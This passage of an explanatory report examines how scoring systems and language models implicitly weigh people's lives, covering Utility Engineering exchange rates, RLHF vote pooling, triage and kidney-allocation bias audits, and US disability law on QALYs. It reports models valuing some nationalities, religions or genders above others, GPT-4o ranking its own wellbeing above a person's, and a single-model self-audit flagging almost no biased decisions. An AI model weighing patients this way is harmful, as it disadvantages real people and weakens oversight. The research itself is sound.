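A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records, so people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking test results, and found that Black patients also had worse-controlled diabetes and blood pressure than white patients with the same score. Even a perfect measure of illness would show only how much patients need care, not how much they would benefit from it.

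### Whose benefit shows up in the data

Both systems scored people lower when their benefit was missing from the records. The liver score's records left out any benefit after the fifth year, when younger patients had the most to gain. Illness that nobody had paid to treat was missing from the cost score's records, and Black patients had more of it.

The size of the effect can be written as a welfare weight. If b is a person's true benefit and v is the share of it that the target captures, the system ranks people by

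score = v × b

This has the same form as one term of the welfare sum, with v in place of the weight w. In the invented liver example, the five-year score captures 4.3 of the older patient's 11.3 years, or 38 per cent, and 2.6 of the younger patient's 27.6 years, or 9 per cent. Each year the older patient stands to gain therefore counts about four times as much as each year the younger patient does. If v were the same for everyone, even a low v would shrink all the scores in proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. But a target that misses only a little of what matters can still rank people unfairly, because the share it misses may differ between them.

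Narayanan and colleagues write that in their experience some difficulty almost always prevents designers from measuring exactly what they want. If so, asking whose needs a target misses is more useful than looking for a perfect target. The answer also affects whether more data would help. Following liver patients for longer would gradually reveal the years that the score leaves out, although a service that wanted to count thirty of those years would have to wait decades or extrapolate. Collecting more bills would not have helped the cost score, because patients who go without treatment don't generate bills.

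## Do language models value some people's lives above others?

The liver score's developers chose to count five years, and the cost score's developers chose to predict bills. A large language model has no comparable target for lives. A company trains it to continue text and then adjusts it using human feedback, but nobody specifies how many Americans equal one Nigerian. If a researcher makes the model choose between saving one group and another, though, it will usually pick one, and thousands of such answers can reveal how much weight it implicitly gives each group's lives.

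The best-known attempt to answer this question is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It reported that GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. That figure comes from several statistical steps, and its meaning depends on all of them.

### From A-or-B answers to an exchange rate

An exchange rate is the number of lives of one kind that a model treats as equal to one life of another kind. Mazeika and colleagues measured it indirectly, by having models choose between short descriptions of outcomes, such as the rescue of 500 Muslims or 600 Christians from terminal illness. They presented two outcomes at a time, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and told it to answer only A or B. They usually asked each question ten times in each order, which gave 20 answers per pair.

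They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that represent how highly the model ranks each outcome, that would best explain the answers. Their statistical model treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If two outcomes have the same mean, the model should choose each half the time. If x's mean is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

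Next, the researchers fitted a curve for each group through the utilities of saving different numbers of its members:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope a measures how strongly the answers depend on the number of lives, and b is the utility of saving one life. The researchers left out groups whose utilities did not fit such a curve well.

The exchange rate comes from the points at which two curves reach the same utility. Suppose both have a slope of 1, and the second is higher by 0.7. One life of the second kind then has the same utility as N lives of the first kind when ln(N) = 0.7, so N is about 2. If the gap is 2.3, N is about 10. For any two curves with the same slope,

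exchange rate = e^(gap ÷ slope)

| Gap between the curves | Exchange rate at slope 1 | Exchange rate at slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 4.1 | 16 |
| 2.3 | 10 | 99 |

Small gaps turn into large ratios because adding to the gap multiplies the exchange rate. The rate also depends on the slope, which is low if a model's answers hardly change with the number of lives. When the slope is low, it takes a very large number of people from one group to offset a slight preference for the other. An exchange rate of 99 could therefore mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that its answers depend little on the number of lives.

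The exchange rate is also not quite a welfare weight. In the welfare sum, saving 200 people from a group is worth twice as much as saving 100, but on a logarithmic curve, going from 100 lives to 200 adds only as much utility as going from one to two.

### What GPT-4o's answers implied

The conference version of Mazeika and colleagues' paper gives GPT-4o's full ranking of lives by country, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The five poorer countries all come before the six richer ones. In a similar test of religions, Muslims came first and Christians last, with about ten Christian lives valued the same as one atheist life.

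GPT-4o's answers also ranked the wellbeing of particular individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They put GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and another AI agent's above that of some well-known people. If asked outright, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's. The ranking emerges only from many comparisons.

Random answers would not produce such a pattern. The researchers tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. More capable models had more consistent preferences, and their utilities were more alike.

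The method has to handle a model's tendency to pick A, or B, regardless of the options. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A whichever option came first. It always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The researchers conclude that answering A both times expressed indifference. Averaging the two orders counts these answers as an even split. Their interpretation is convincing for the car, since GPT-4o's choices change sensibly with the amount of money.

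Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether superficial changes to the prompt affected the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the instructions, relabelled the options and put unrelated programming text before the questions. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. But a high correlation across a wide range of outcomes mostly shows that a model consistently ranks very good things above very bad ones. The gap between two groups' utilities could still change by a few tenths, which would considerably change the exchange rate between the groups.

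### Good news or a choice of whom to save?

Critics soon objected online that the models were asked which state of the world is better, not whom to save. Suppose the news is that someone has survived malaria. In Nigeria, where the disease is common, this is good news. In the United States, it also means that someone caught malaria there, which is unusual and could point to an outbreak. A person who valued the two lives equally could still prefer the news from Nigeria.

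Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. Their outcomes make sense only relative to a baseline, and because the prompt doesn't specify one, each model can assume its own. They report finding little distortion from this in practice.

One critic reran the released code on GPT-4o and then reworded the options. The model had originally chosen between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims, but each reworded option also stated that the other group would die.

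| | Published result | Rerun, original wording | Rerun, cost stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | about 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | about 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Most of the difference between the groups disappeared, although Nigerians still ranked above Japanese people and Japanese people above Americans. The critic doubted that the remaining differences were distinguishable from noise.

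The paper's lead author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities need not match. He also said that the exchange rates barely changed when the team specified that the patients would otherwise die, and that they came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it weakens the main finding, because the figure of ten may reflect what else a model infers from the news as well as the relative value of two lives.

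An informal repeat in late 2025 applied a similar method to newer models and other groups. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but valued white people's lives at about a twentieth of others'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white people's lives at about an eighth of Black people's. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 resembled GPT-5, while Grok 4 Fast was close to equal across race and sex. Large differences therefore appeared in several models besides GPT-4o, but not in all of them. The same objection about wording applies to this repeat.

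Of the immigration groups in the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest and "illegal aliens" second lowest, though the two labels cover largely the same people. That is hard to explain as a judgement about people, so part of what the method measures must be the model's response to the words themselves, including the kinds of text they usually appear in.

Answers can also change over time. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports asking the same version of GPT-4o, on two dates nine days apart, whether to sacrifice one person to save several in a trolley problem. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30 to 14 per cent. If the share of answers favouring one of two equal-sized groups fell by as much, the exchange rate would change by a factor of about 1.7, assuming a slope of 1 and a combined variance of 1. Forced choices may vary less than this, because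 GPT-4o could decline to answer the trolley question. Mazeika and colleagues found that their fitted utilities barely changed when they varied the randomness setting.

### The same choices in a news article and a Reddit post

People seldom ask a chatbot directly to rank outcomes. They are more likely to ask for an essay or a script, which may involve a value judgement. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tasks affect models' choices. The five models tested were two sizes of Llama, a Qwen model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made its choices in five contexts. One prompt contained only the question, and the others asked the model to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

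The test had 50 outcomes in six categories: human life, money, animals, AI agency, world events and the model's own fate. The human-life outcomes included preventing one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven world regions. The researchers asked each model to choose between the outcomes in all 1,225 possible pairs, ten times in each order. Their prompt let the model reason briefly before choosing, which the original prompt did not. They also repeated the experiment with one-word answers and found the same general patterns.

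The broad ranking was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two contexts, where 1 means an identical order. Models consistently ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. Individual outcomes were less stable. Trhlik and colleagues found that 60.8 per cent of them changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Across all comparisons of a single outcome between two contexts, 21.9 per cent showed a significant change.

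Human life was one of the less stable categories. Its outcomes moved by an average of 2.9 places between contexts, compared with 1.4 for world events such as nuclear war. Within this category, the correlation between the two most different contexts was only 0.42 for Qwen. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.96, so Claude ranked the human-life outcomes in almost the same order in every context, but their position relative to other outcomes changed. For six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog script, and for none in the other three contexts.

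For each pair of outcomes, the researchers then divided the highest exchange rate from the five contexts by the lowest. The median ratio was 2.47, ranging from 1.69 for the smaller Llama model to 3.68 for Claude. For human-life outcomes measured against $1 million, the typical ratio was 1.84.

Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates differently from the original method, so these results do not mean that the ten-to-one rate between American and Japanese lives would move by a factor of 2.47. They divided one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set to zero. If saving a person from one country has a utility of 2.3 and saving a person from another has a utility of 3.0, their exchange rate is 3.0 ÷ 2.3, or about 1.3. On curves with a slope of 1, the original method would give e^0.7, or about 2. Dividing utilities can also produce enormous swings when an outcome is close to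 "no change", because the divisor is then near zero. This may be why a twentieth of the pairs shifted by a factor of about 38 or more.

Taking the highest and lowest of five estimates also exaggerates the change, since random error alone would make them differ. A companion experiment, in which models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture, beauty and democracy, gives some idea of how much of the effect is noise. For the larger Llama model, changing the context significantly affected 37 per cent of the comparisons between rankings, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the prompt and 5 per cent for changing the randomness setting. The context effect is therefore probably real, though its exact size for human lives is uncertain.

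The bare question also seems to be a context with its own effects, although earlier studies treated it as a neutral way to find out what a model prefers. In the country experiment, all five models leaned more towards rich countries under the bare question than they did on average across contexts. In the utility experiment, the bare question gave the most divergent rankings after the Reddit post.

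### Is there one stable set of weights?

The evidence indicates that language models have consistent preferences between very different outcomes, and that some have repeatedly favored some groups of people over others. GPT-4o ranked Americans below Japanese people under both wordings, which suggests that the direction of a bias can be more stable than its size. The size changes so much with the wording and the task that no single exchange rate describes a model.

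A language model's preferences may be consistent only on certain kinds of question. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested language models on trade-offs specific to AI systems and found that coherent preferences were rare. This counts against assuming that a model has one system of values behind all its answers, though it is not direct evidence about how models value human lives.

Weights that change with the prompt can still do harm. A hospital or charity that used a language model to rank people would probably run it with a fixed prompt, so the weights that came with that prompt would affect everyone on the list. An audit using a different prompt could miss them. For the same reason, researchers can't use the ten-to-one figure to predict how GPT-4o would choose between two patients, and have to test that separately.

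### How pooled votes can create weights

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models develop similar preferences because they learn from largely the same text before human ratings are used to adjust them. Trhlik and colleagues also think this early training is the more likely source, since the effects of context appeared in models from three countries. A later stage of training could also lead models to value some people's lives above others, through a mechanism that is easier to describe mathematically.

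In that stage, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer pools their choices and uses them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores. A common form of reward model assumes that

P(raters choose X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

where r is an answer's score. The scores depend on how many raters prefer an answer, which is different from how much it matters to them.

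Suppose that 70 per cent of people gain 1 unit of benefit from answer X and nothing from Y, while the other 30 per cent gain 10 units from Y and nothing from X. If everybody votes for the better answer for them, X wins 70 per cent of the comparisons and its score is higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. The welfare sum gives the opposite result:

X: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
Y: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0

X wins the pooled vote, although Y would produce more than four times as much benefit. Each person has one vote, so a vote represents 1 unit of benefit for someone in the majority and 10 for someone in the minority. In effect, a unit of benefit to the minority counts a tenth as much as a unit to the majority. Nobody chose that weighting, and it would arise even if the raters were perfectly representative of the population.

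Real raters make mistakes, which can reveal a little about how strongly they feel. People who hardly care may choose almost at random, while those with a lot at stake are more consistent. If each person's votes follow the formula above, with their own benefits in place of the scores, members of the majority choose X about 73 per cent of the time and members of the minority almost never do. X's overall share falls to 51 per cent, so it still wins narrowly. This helps only up to a point, because the minority already almost never choose X, and raising their gain from 10 to 1,000 would hardly change the result.

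### The link to Borda counting

With more than two answers, the reward model's ranking matches the Borda count, a voting method that gives an answer one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the connection in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). For the formula above, if raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted share of wins, added up over all its rivals, equal to its actual total. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores rank the answers by their actual totals, which are their average Borda points.

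This can change the winner in the earlier example. Suppose the raters also see two worse answers, V and W. The majority ranks the four answers X, Y, V, W, and the minority ranks them Y, V, W, X.

| Answer | Wins against the other three, as shares of voters | Borda points per voter |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Y | 0.3 + 1 + 1 | 2.3 |
| V | 0.3 + 0 + 1 | 1.3 |
| W | 0.3 + 0 + 0 | 0.3 |

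Y now gets the highest score, although 70 per cent of people still prefer X to Y and nobody's benefit from either has changed. With the extra answers included, the minority ranks X last, which is a rough sign of how much it dislikes X. A different pair of extra answers might not have had this effect. The weight people receive can therefore depend on which answers the developer chooses to compare.

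### Remedies and what they can recover

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers can treat a wide range as a warning that people may disagree, but they can't tell from it whose benefit is larger.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) instead learns separate reward models for groups with different preferences, then trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group does worst. Given the true benefits in the example with two answers, the model would give X in 10 cases out of 11 and Y in the other, and each group would gain 0.91 on average. The minority would no longer get nothing, but the total benefit would still be far below the 3.0 from always giving Y.

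*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a training method can fall short of the best possible average benefit. In the two-answer example, the best average is 3.0 and the pooled votes achieve 0.7, a ratio of about 4.3. The paper shows that Nash learning, which selects a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons, has the best possible worst-case guarantee, while standard methods can do much worse. Nash learning would still select X in this example because X wins the only comparison.

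Changing the voting rule cannot solve that part of the problem. If the minority gained only 0.1 from Y instead of 10, people who always vote for their preferred answer would cast the same votes, but X would be the better choice. No method that uses only the votes can distinguish the two cases. Developers would need to ask raters how much each answer matters, much as health economists do with time trade-offs. They would then have to decide how to compare different people's replies, and some raters might exaggerate.

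Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's preferences more directly. They used a language model to simulate panels of six citizens, based on US census profiles, and trained a small Llama model to match the panels' votes. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias visibly fell. But this method also counts votes without measuring what is at stake for each person. The simulated citizens were all American, which is a serious limitation for correcting how a model weighs American lives against Nigerian or Japanese ones.

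A link between pooled votes and the measured exchange rates has not been established. Pooling votes could lead training to give some people's benefits less weight, but this does not explain why GPT-4o ranked Nigerians above Americans. Researchers could investigate by using the same prompts to measure a model's exchange rates before and after training on human comparisons. If the rates were already unequal before that training, pooled votes could not be their original source.

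## What do language models do when they make the triage decision?

Researchers calculate exchange rates between lives from a model's choices between one-line outcomes. A hospital using a language model for triage would instead give it patients' records and ask how urgent each case is or which of two patients should get the bed. Researchers have tested models on both tasks, mostly by changing one fact about a patient, such as gender, and checking whether the answer changes.

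The largest such audit in emergency medicine is a 2025 paper by Mahmud Omar, Shelly Soffer and colleagues, which Mount Sinai, the New York health system behind it, describes in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* The team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*. Although the clinical details stayed the same, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They recommended mental health assessments roughly six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The patterns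 appeared in all nine models.

It is less clear who gained from this. In a crowded emergency department, a more urgent rating moves a patient up the queue, so some of these labels would have raised a patient's weight. But an unnecessary procedure or psychiatric referral can do harm. The income result is easier to interpret, because richer patients got more scans for the same symptoms.

### Swapping a patient's gender

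In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) focused on gender. They took 9,346 cases from a Boston hospital's emergency records, added invented first names, and made a copy of each with the opposite gender and a matching name. Five models then rated every version on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

| Model | Pairs rated differently | Pairs rated differently with name, age and gender removed | Times the woman was rated less urgent, for each time the man was | Net gap against women (percentage points) |
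|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

The last column follows from the others. If f is the share of pairs rated differently and r is the ratio in the fourth column, then

net gap = f × (r − 1) ÷ (r + 1)

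With DeepSeek, the woman got the less urgent rating in about 8.2 per cent of pairs and the man did in about 3.8 per cent, a difference of about 4.4 percentage points (12.0 × 1.15 ÷ 3.15).

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because each gave the two versions of a case different ratings in more than 5 per cent of pairs. The third column casts doubt on this, because DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron gave different ratings about as often, or more often, after name, age and gender were removed. With those details gone, the two versions should be the same text, so any remaining differences must come from randomness in the model's output. Young and Matthews measured this randomness directly only for Gemini, which gave different ratings to 2 of 499 repeated cases.

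The net gap is better evidence, since random errors should affect women and men equally. By that measure, DeepSeek and Gemini disadvantaged women, GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral were close to neutral, and Nemotron slightly disadvantaged men. The gap was widest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Gemini's ratio rose with age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 or over. In studies of real heart attacks, by contrast, the excess risk of death is greatest for younger women.

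In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from Bordeaux University Hospital to copy the urgency ratings staff had given, then swapped the sex in 72,444 test records. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get the less urgent rating. When they repeated the test with Boston records, the difference was 2.2 points. On the same scale, the gap Young and Matthews found for Gemini is similar, and the gap they found for DeepSeek is two to four times as large. They describe their effects as much larger than Bordeaux's, but they compare a ratio with a difference in percentage points.

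The Bordeaux model learned from staff decisions, so its gap may reflect a gap in those decisions. Guerra-Adames and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about staff behaviour and call the effects small. The average difference in Bordeaux was about a hundredth of a level on the five-level scale. That hardly matters for an individual patient, but it could affect who waits longer across many thousands of visits.

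### Removing the labels

Deleting gender from the record is the obvious remedy, and the gap disappeared when Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on records without markers of sex. Partial deletion is riskier. Changing the sex only in the written notes made the model rate patients as more urgent on balance, while changing it only in the data table made it rate them as less urgent, whether the change was from male to female or the reverse. The model may have been responding to the contradiction that either edit leaves in the record.

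Young and Matthews cite work by Zhang showing that indirect clues to who a patient is, such as medicine names or the way a complaint is phrased, can trigger bias in emergency triage even after explicit labels are removed. A test that only swaps gender would miss this, because both versions of the case keep the same medicines and complaint.

Young and Matthews think DeepSeek's remaining bias comes from age rather than medicines or phrasing. Their ratio was 1.25 when they removed name and gender, and 1.00 when they also removed age. But the first figure compares an unlabelled record with the original, which still states the patient's gender, while the second compares two unlabelled records. The drop therefore doesn't isolate the effect of age, and Zhang's explanation remains possible.

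### Choosing between two kidney patients

A model can rate urgency one patient at a time, but it has to choose between patients when allocating a donated kidney. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, with people who had answered similar questions in earlier studies. In the first test, each model chose between two patients who differed in age, daily drinks or number of dependants, and answered the same 14 questions 60 times.

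When only one attribute differed, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people that younger patients and lighter drinkers should come first. They agreed less with people about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually preferred the patient with fewer dependants, whereas most people preferred the patient with more.

Larger differences appeared when attributes conflicted. In the second test, patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants tended to put age before drinking, but many models did the reverse. Some models decided by a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient in every pairing, regardless of health or drinking, which in effect excludes a 70-year-old whenever a 30-year-old is also waiting. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 likewise always chose the patient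 who drank less. People made more exceptions, and might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

These priorities depended partly on whether the chat included the previous questions and answers, as it normally did. When the researchers started a new chat for each question, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. A hospital could therefore change who gets an organ by choosing whether to keep the model's earlier decisions in the chat.

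A third test used cases known to divide people. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and to how much a patient would work after the transplant. People gave more weight to obesity and time on the waiting list. People were also often willing to pass over the patient with fewer serious crimes for the sake of the other patient's children, but many models were not.

### Declining to choose

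Dickerson and colleagues also gave respondents the option to flip a coin. People used this option across most scenarios, while the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for instance to say that the patients were too similar or that more information was needed, made little difference for most models.

The models' answers were also more uniform than people's when they had to choose. Across the 14 original questions, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 per cent (Llama 3.3) to 6.2 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of a model's answers. A single model naturally disagrees with itself less than many people disagree with each other, but Dickerson and colleagues point out that a hospital would use one model for many decisions. If different people made each decision, the kinds of patients most people pass over would still sometimes get a kidney, but a single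 model could turn them down almost every time.

Training the model Qwen-3-14B on 3,960 choices by 132 people raised its accuracy in predicting their later choices from 58.0 to 76.7 per cent. A simple decision tree trained on the same choices did slightly better. The trained models also began to flip coins, but mostly when the person had made a choice.

Three of the same researchers later found the opposite problem in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), which tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. Patient A had no harmful habits, while patient B had drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly. On a five-point scale, the models rated B's responsibility for this behaviour at 4.43 on average, almost the same as the human average of 4.42. Most people gave the kidney to A, but the models generally allocated it at random. Extended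 reasoning, if anything, made them more likely to choose at random.

Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgement and consequence, but the two can be consistent. Someone can think a heavy drinker is responsible for drinking and also that hospitals should not ration care according to blame. The models' answers supported the second view and described favouring A because of B's behaviour as unfair, so their choices matched their stated principle.

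These models' randomizing is harder to explain, because models in the earlier study rarely flipped a coin and usually favoured lighter drinkers. The questions about blame probably didn't cause the difference, since the results were similar when the researchers asked each question separately. The models themselves may differ. The wording may also matter, because the later scenarios state that A gets the treatment because of B's behaviour, which invites an objection. Neither study separates these explanations.

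A model may also apply its principles differently to different patients. *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare* describes a test in which nine models answered 100 yes-or-no questions that set one ethical principle against another, with and without 53 labels for people's social background. As the title states, bias linked to these labels altered the decisions. Asking a model about its general principles is therefore a poor substitute for testing its choices.

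### When choices don't form a ranking

To turn choices between pairs of patients into a waiting list, the choices have to fit together. If a model prefers Ann to Bob, Bob to Cal and Cal to Ann, no ranking matches all three choices, and no set of welfare weights can explain them. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked for such circles when Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models compared emergency patients, or households seeking help with homelessness. They used a standard measure:

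consistency = 1 − (circular triples ÷ the largest possible number of circular triples)

Five patients form ten triples, and at most five of these can be circular, so one circular triple gives a consistency of 0.8. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair on a long list would score close to 0.

Llama was the most consistent within a single run, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. A hospital would need to check both kinds of consistency, because if a model ranks patient A above B, B above C, and C above A, each patient's place depends on how the software resolves the circle. Neither check detects bias against a group, since a model that always put disabled patients last could still be consistent.

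### One model or nine agents

Companies often divide such decisions among several agents, which are separate calls to a model with different roles. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a disaster in which patients arrived needing scarce hospital beds. Each patient was paired with another who had the same injuries but differed in one attribute, such as nationality, religion or body type. In one version, GPT-4o mini assessed the patients, allocated the beds and audited its own decisions. In the other, nine agents using the same model split the work, with four assessing, three allocating and two auditing.

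Splitting the work among nine agents did not measurably reduce bias. The twins' outcomes differed in 79 of 1,152 pairs (6.9 per cent) with the single model and 70 (6.1 per cent) with nine agents. Arslan attributes these differences to the changed attribute, but did not test how often two identical patients would have been treated differently, so some may be due to chance, as in the gender tests.

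The separate auditors did make bias easier to find. When the single model checked its own work, it flagged well under 1 per cent of decisions for any of the five rules it was meant to follow, while the separate auditors flagged between 7 and 62 per cent, depending on the rule. Some of the auditors' flags may have been false alarms, but the single model flagged so few decisions that its checks were of little use.

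Arslan also varied the flow of patients, the number of beds (five or eight) and how many cases the auditors could review, but reports a clear effect only for the last. With unlimited reviews, 7 of 38 biased outcomes went undetected, compared with 14 of 32 with one review per time step. Under that limit, the auditors were about as good at spotting bias in the cases they reviewed, but they reviewed only two-thirds of the biased ones. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first, such as refusals and those whose reasons mentioned a protected attribute, raised that share to 92 per cent without adding reviews. The share of biased outcomes that went undetected fell from 44 to 21 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

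So the division of labour exposed bias when the auditors had time, but much of it stayed hidden when they did not. The numbers are small and come from one small model, but the problem is practical because a hospital rationing beds is likely to be short of reviewers too.

### Disability and other gaps

Disability was central to the complaints about triage protocols, but it barely features in these experiments. Neither the gender and kidney studies nor the disaster simulation varied it. Young and Matthews mention a review of 38 studies of bias in clinical language models that covers disability along with race, gender, age and language. They also cite a review of 24 studies that found gender bias and racial bias in more than 90 per cent of them.

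The imbalance may exist partly because disability is harder to test. Changing a patient's gender usually leaves the expected benefit of treatment about the same, whereas adding muscular dystrophy may change it. Researchers could start with disabilities that have little effect on survival, such as blindness or a stable learning disability. They could also check whether models wrongly count a patient's lifelong inability to speak as a sign of new brain damage, as the SOFA score does.

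Written cases also leave out much of what a triage nurse sees, such as how hard a patient is breathing or whether they can walk. With better evidence, a model might rely less on gender, or it might react to more clues. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. The two kidney studies reached opposite results about randomizing, so findings from older models may not apply to current ones.

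The largest gap in these experiments is that none of them gave a model a goal, such as maximizing life-years, and then changed it to see whether the model's choices changed. In the earlier ventilator example, switching from lives to life-years changed who got the machines. If a hospital told a language model to maximize life-years and the model did so accurately, that instruction would set most of the weights, and the model's own leanings would affect only close calls.

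The nearest evidence comes from Young and Matthews, who told models to consider only clinical severity and ignore demographics. With that instruction, Gemini's net gap against women shrank from 1.7 to 0.6 points, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. GPT-4.1 Nano's gap went from 0.5 points against women to 4.2 points against men. An instruction can therefore considerably change how a model weighs different patients, though not always as intended.

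## Which objectives does the law forbid?

An American hospital would probably break federal law if it told a language model to maximize QALYs when ranking patients, but probably not if it told the model to maximize the number of patients who survive. Few laws distinguish between objectives this directly. More often, laws impose duties on whoever uses an algorithm or prohibit some of its unequal effects. Germany's constitution requires the state to protect disabled people in triage.

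### Discounting the value of added years

The most direct ban is *Value assessment methods* (2024), a regulation at 45 CFR 84.57. HHS issued it in May 2024 under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. It applies to anyone who receives HHS money, including most hospitals and state Medicaid agencies. They may not use a tool that puts a lower value on extending life "on the basis of disability" to deny people a service or give them an unequal opportunity to receive it. The ban includes tools used under contract or licence, so a hospital can't avoid it by buying its software from a vendor.

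The wording covers any "measure, assessment, or tool", whether it is a spreadsheet or a neural network. The table applies this wording to patient B from the earlier ventilator example, who has a muscle disease. HHS declined to approve or ban methods by name, so the table's results are inferences from the wording and HHS's explanations.

| Objective | How it counts saving B | Under 84.57 | Under HHS's other rules for a crisis |
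|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | The same as saving anyone else | Allowed | Allowed if the survival estimate is accurate |
| Life-years | Each year counts fully, but B has fewer than A | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| QALYs | Each year counts as half a year | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Equal value life years | Each year counts as much as anyone's, but B has fewer than A | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
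| Lives per ventilator day | Half as much as saving A, because B needs the machine longer | Unclear | Probably forbidden |

A tool can violate the rule even if disabled patients do as well as others overall. In an earlier example, a better quality of life made up for the discount on a disabled patient's added years, so that patient gained as many QALYs as a nondisabled one. HHS explains in the preamble to the 2024 rule that such an improvement does not excuse the discount, even if it fully offsets the discount. By the same reasoning, a triage score based 90 per cent on short-term survival and 10 per cent on QALYs could be illegal if the QALY part affected who got treatment.

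This rule is probably a problem for GRACE. GRACE discounts disabled people's added years less than QALYs do, but the rule has no exception for small discounts.

### What the ban misses

Some commenters asked HHS to also ban measures that discount improvements in quality of life. HHS refused, because measures that reward such improvements often benefit disabled people. It also took no position on whether the public or patients should supply the quality scores. A payer using equal value life years can therefore still rely on the public's view of life in a wheelchair when it values a treatment that improves mobility.

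Researchers may still calculate QALYs, but recipients of HHS money can't always use the results. In an example from HHS, a state Medicaid agency reads a study that lists several possible prices for a drug, each calculated by a different method. The agency can negotiate using a price from a method that values everyone's added years equally, but it may break the rule if it uses the QALY price.

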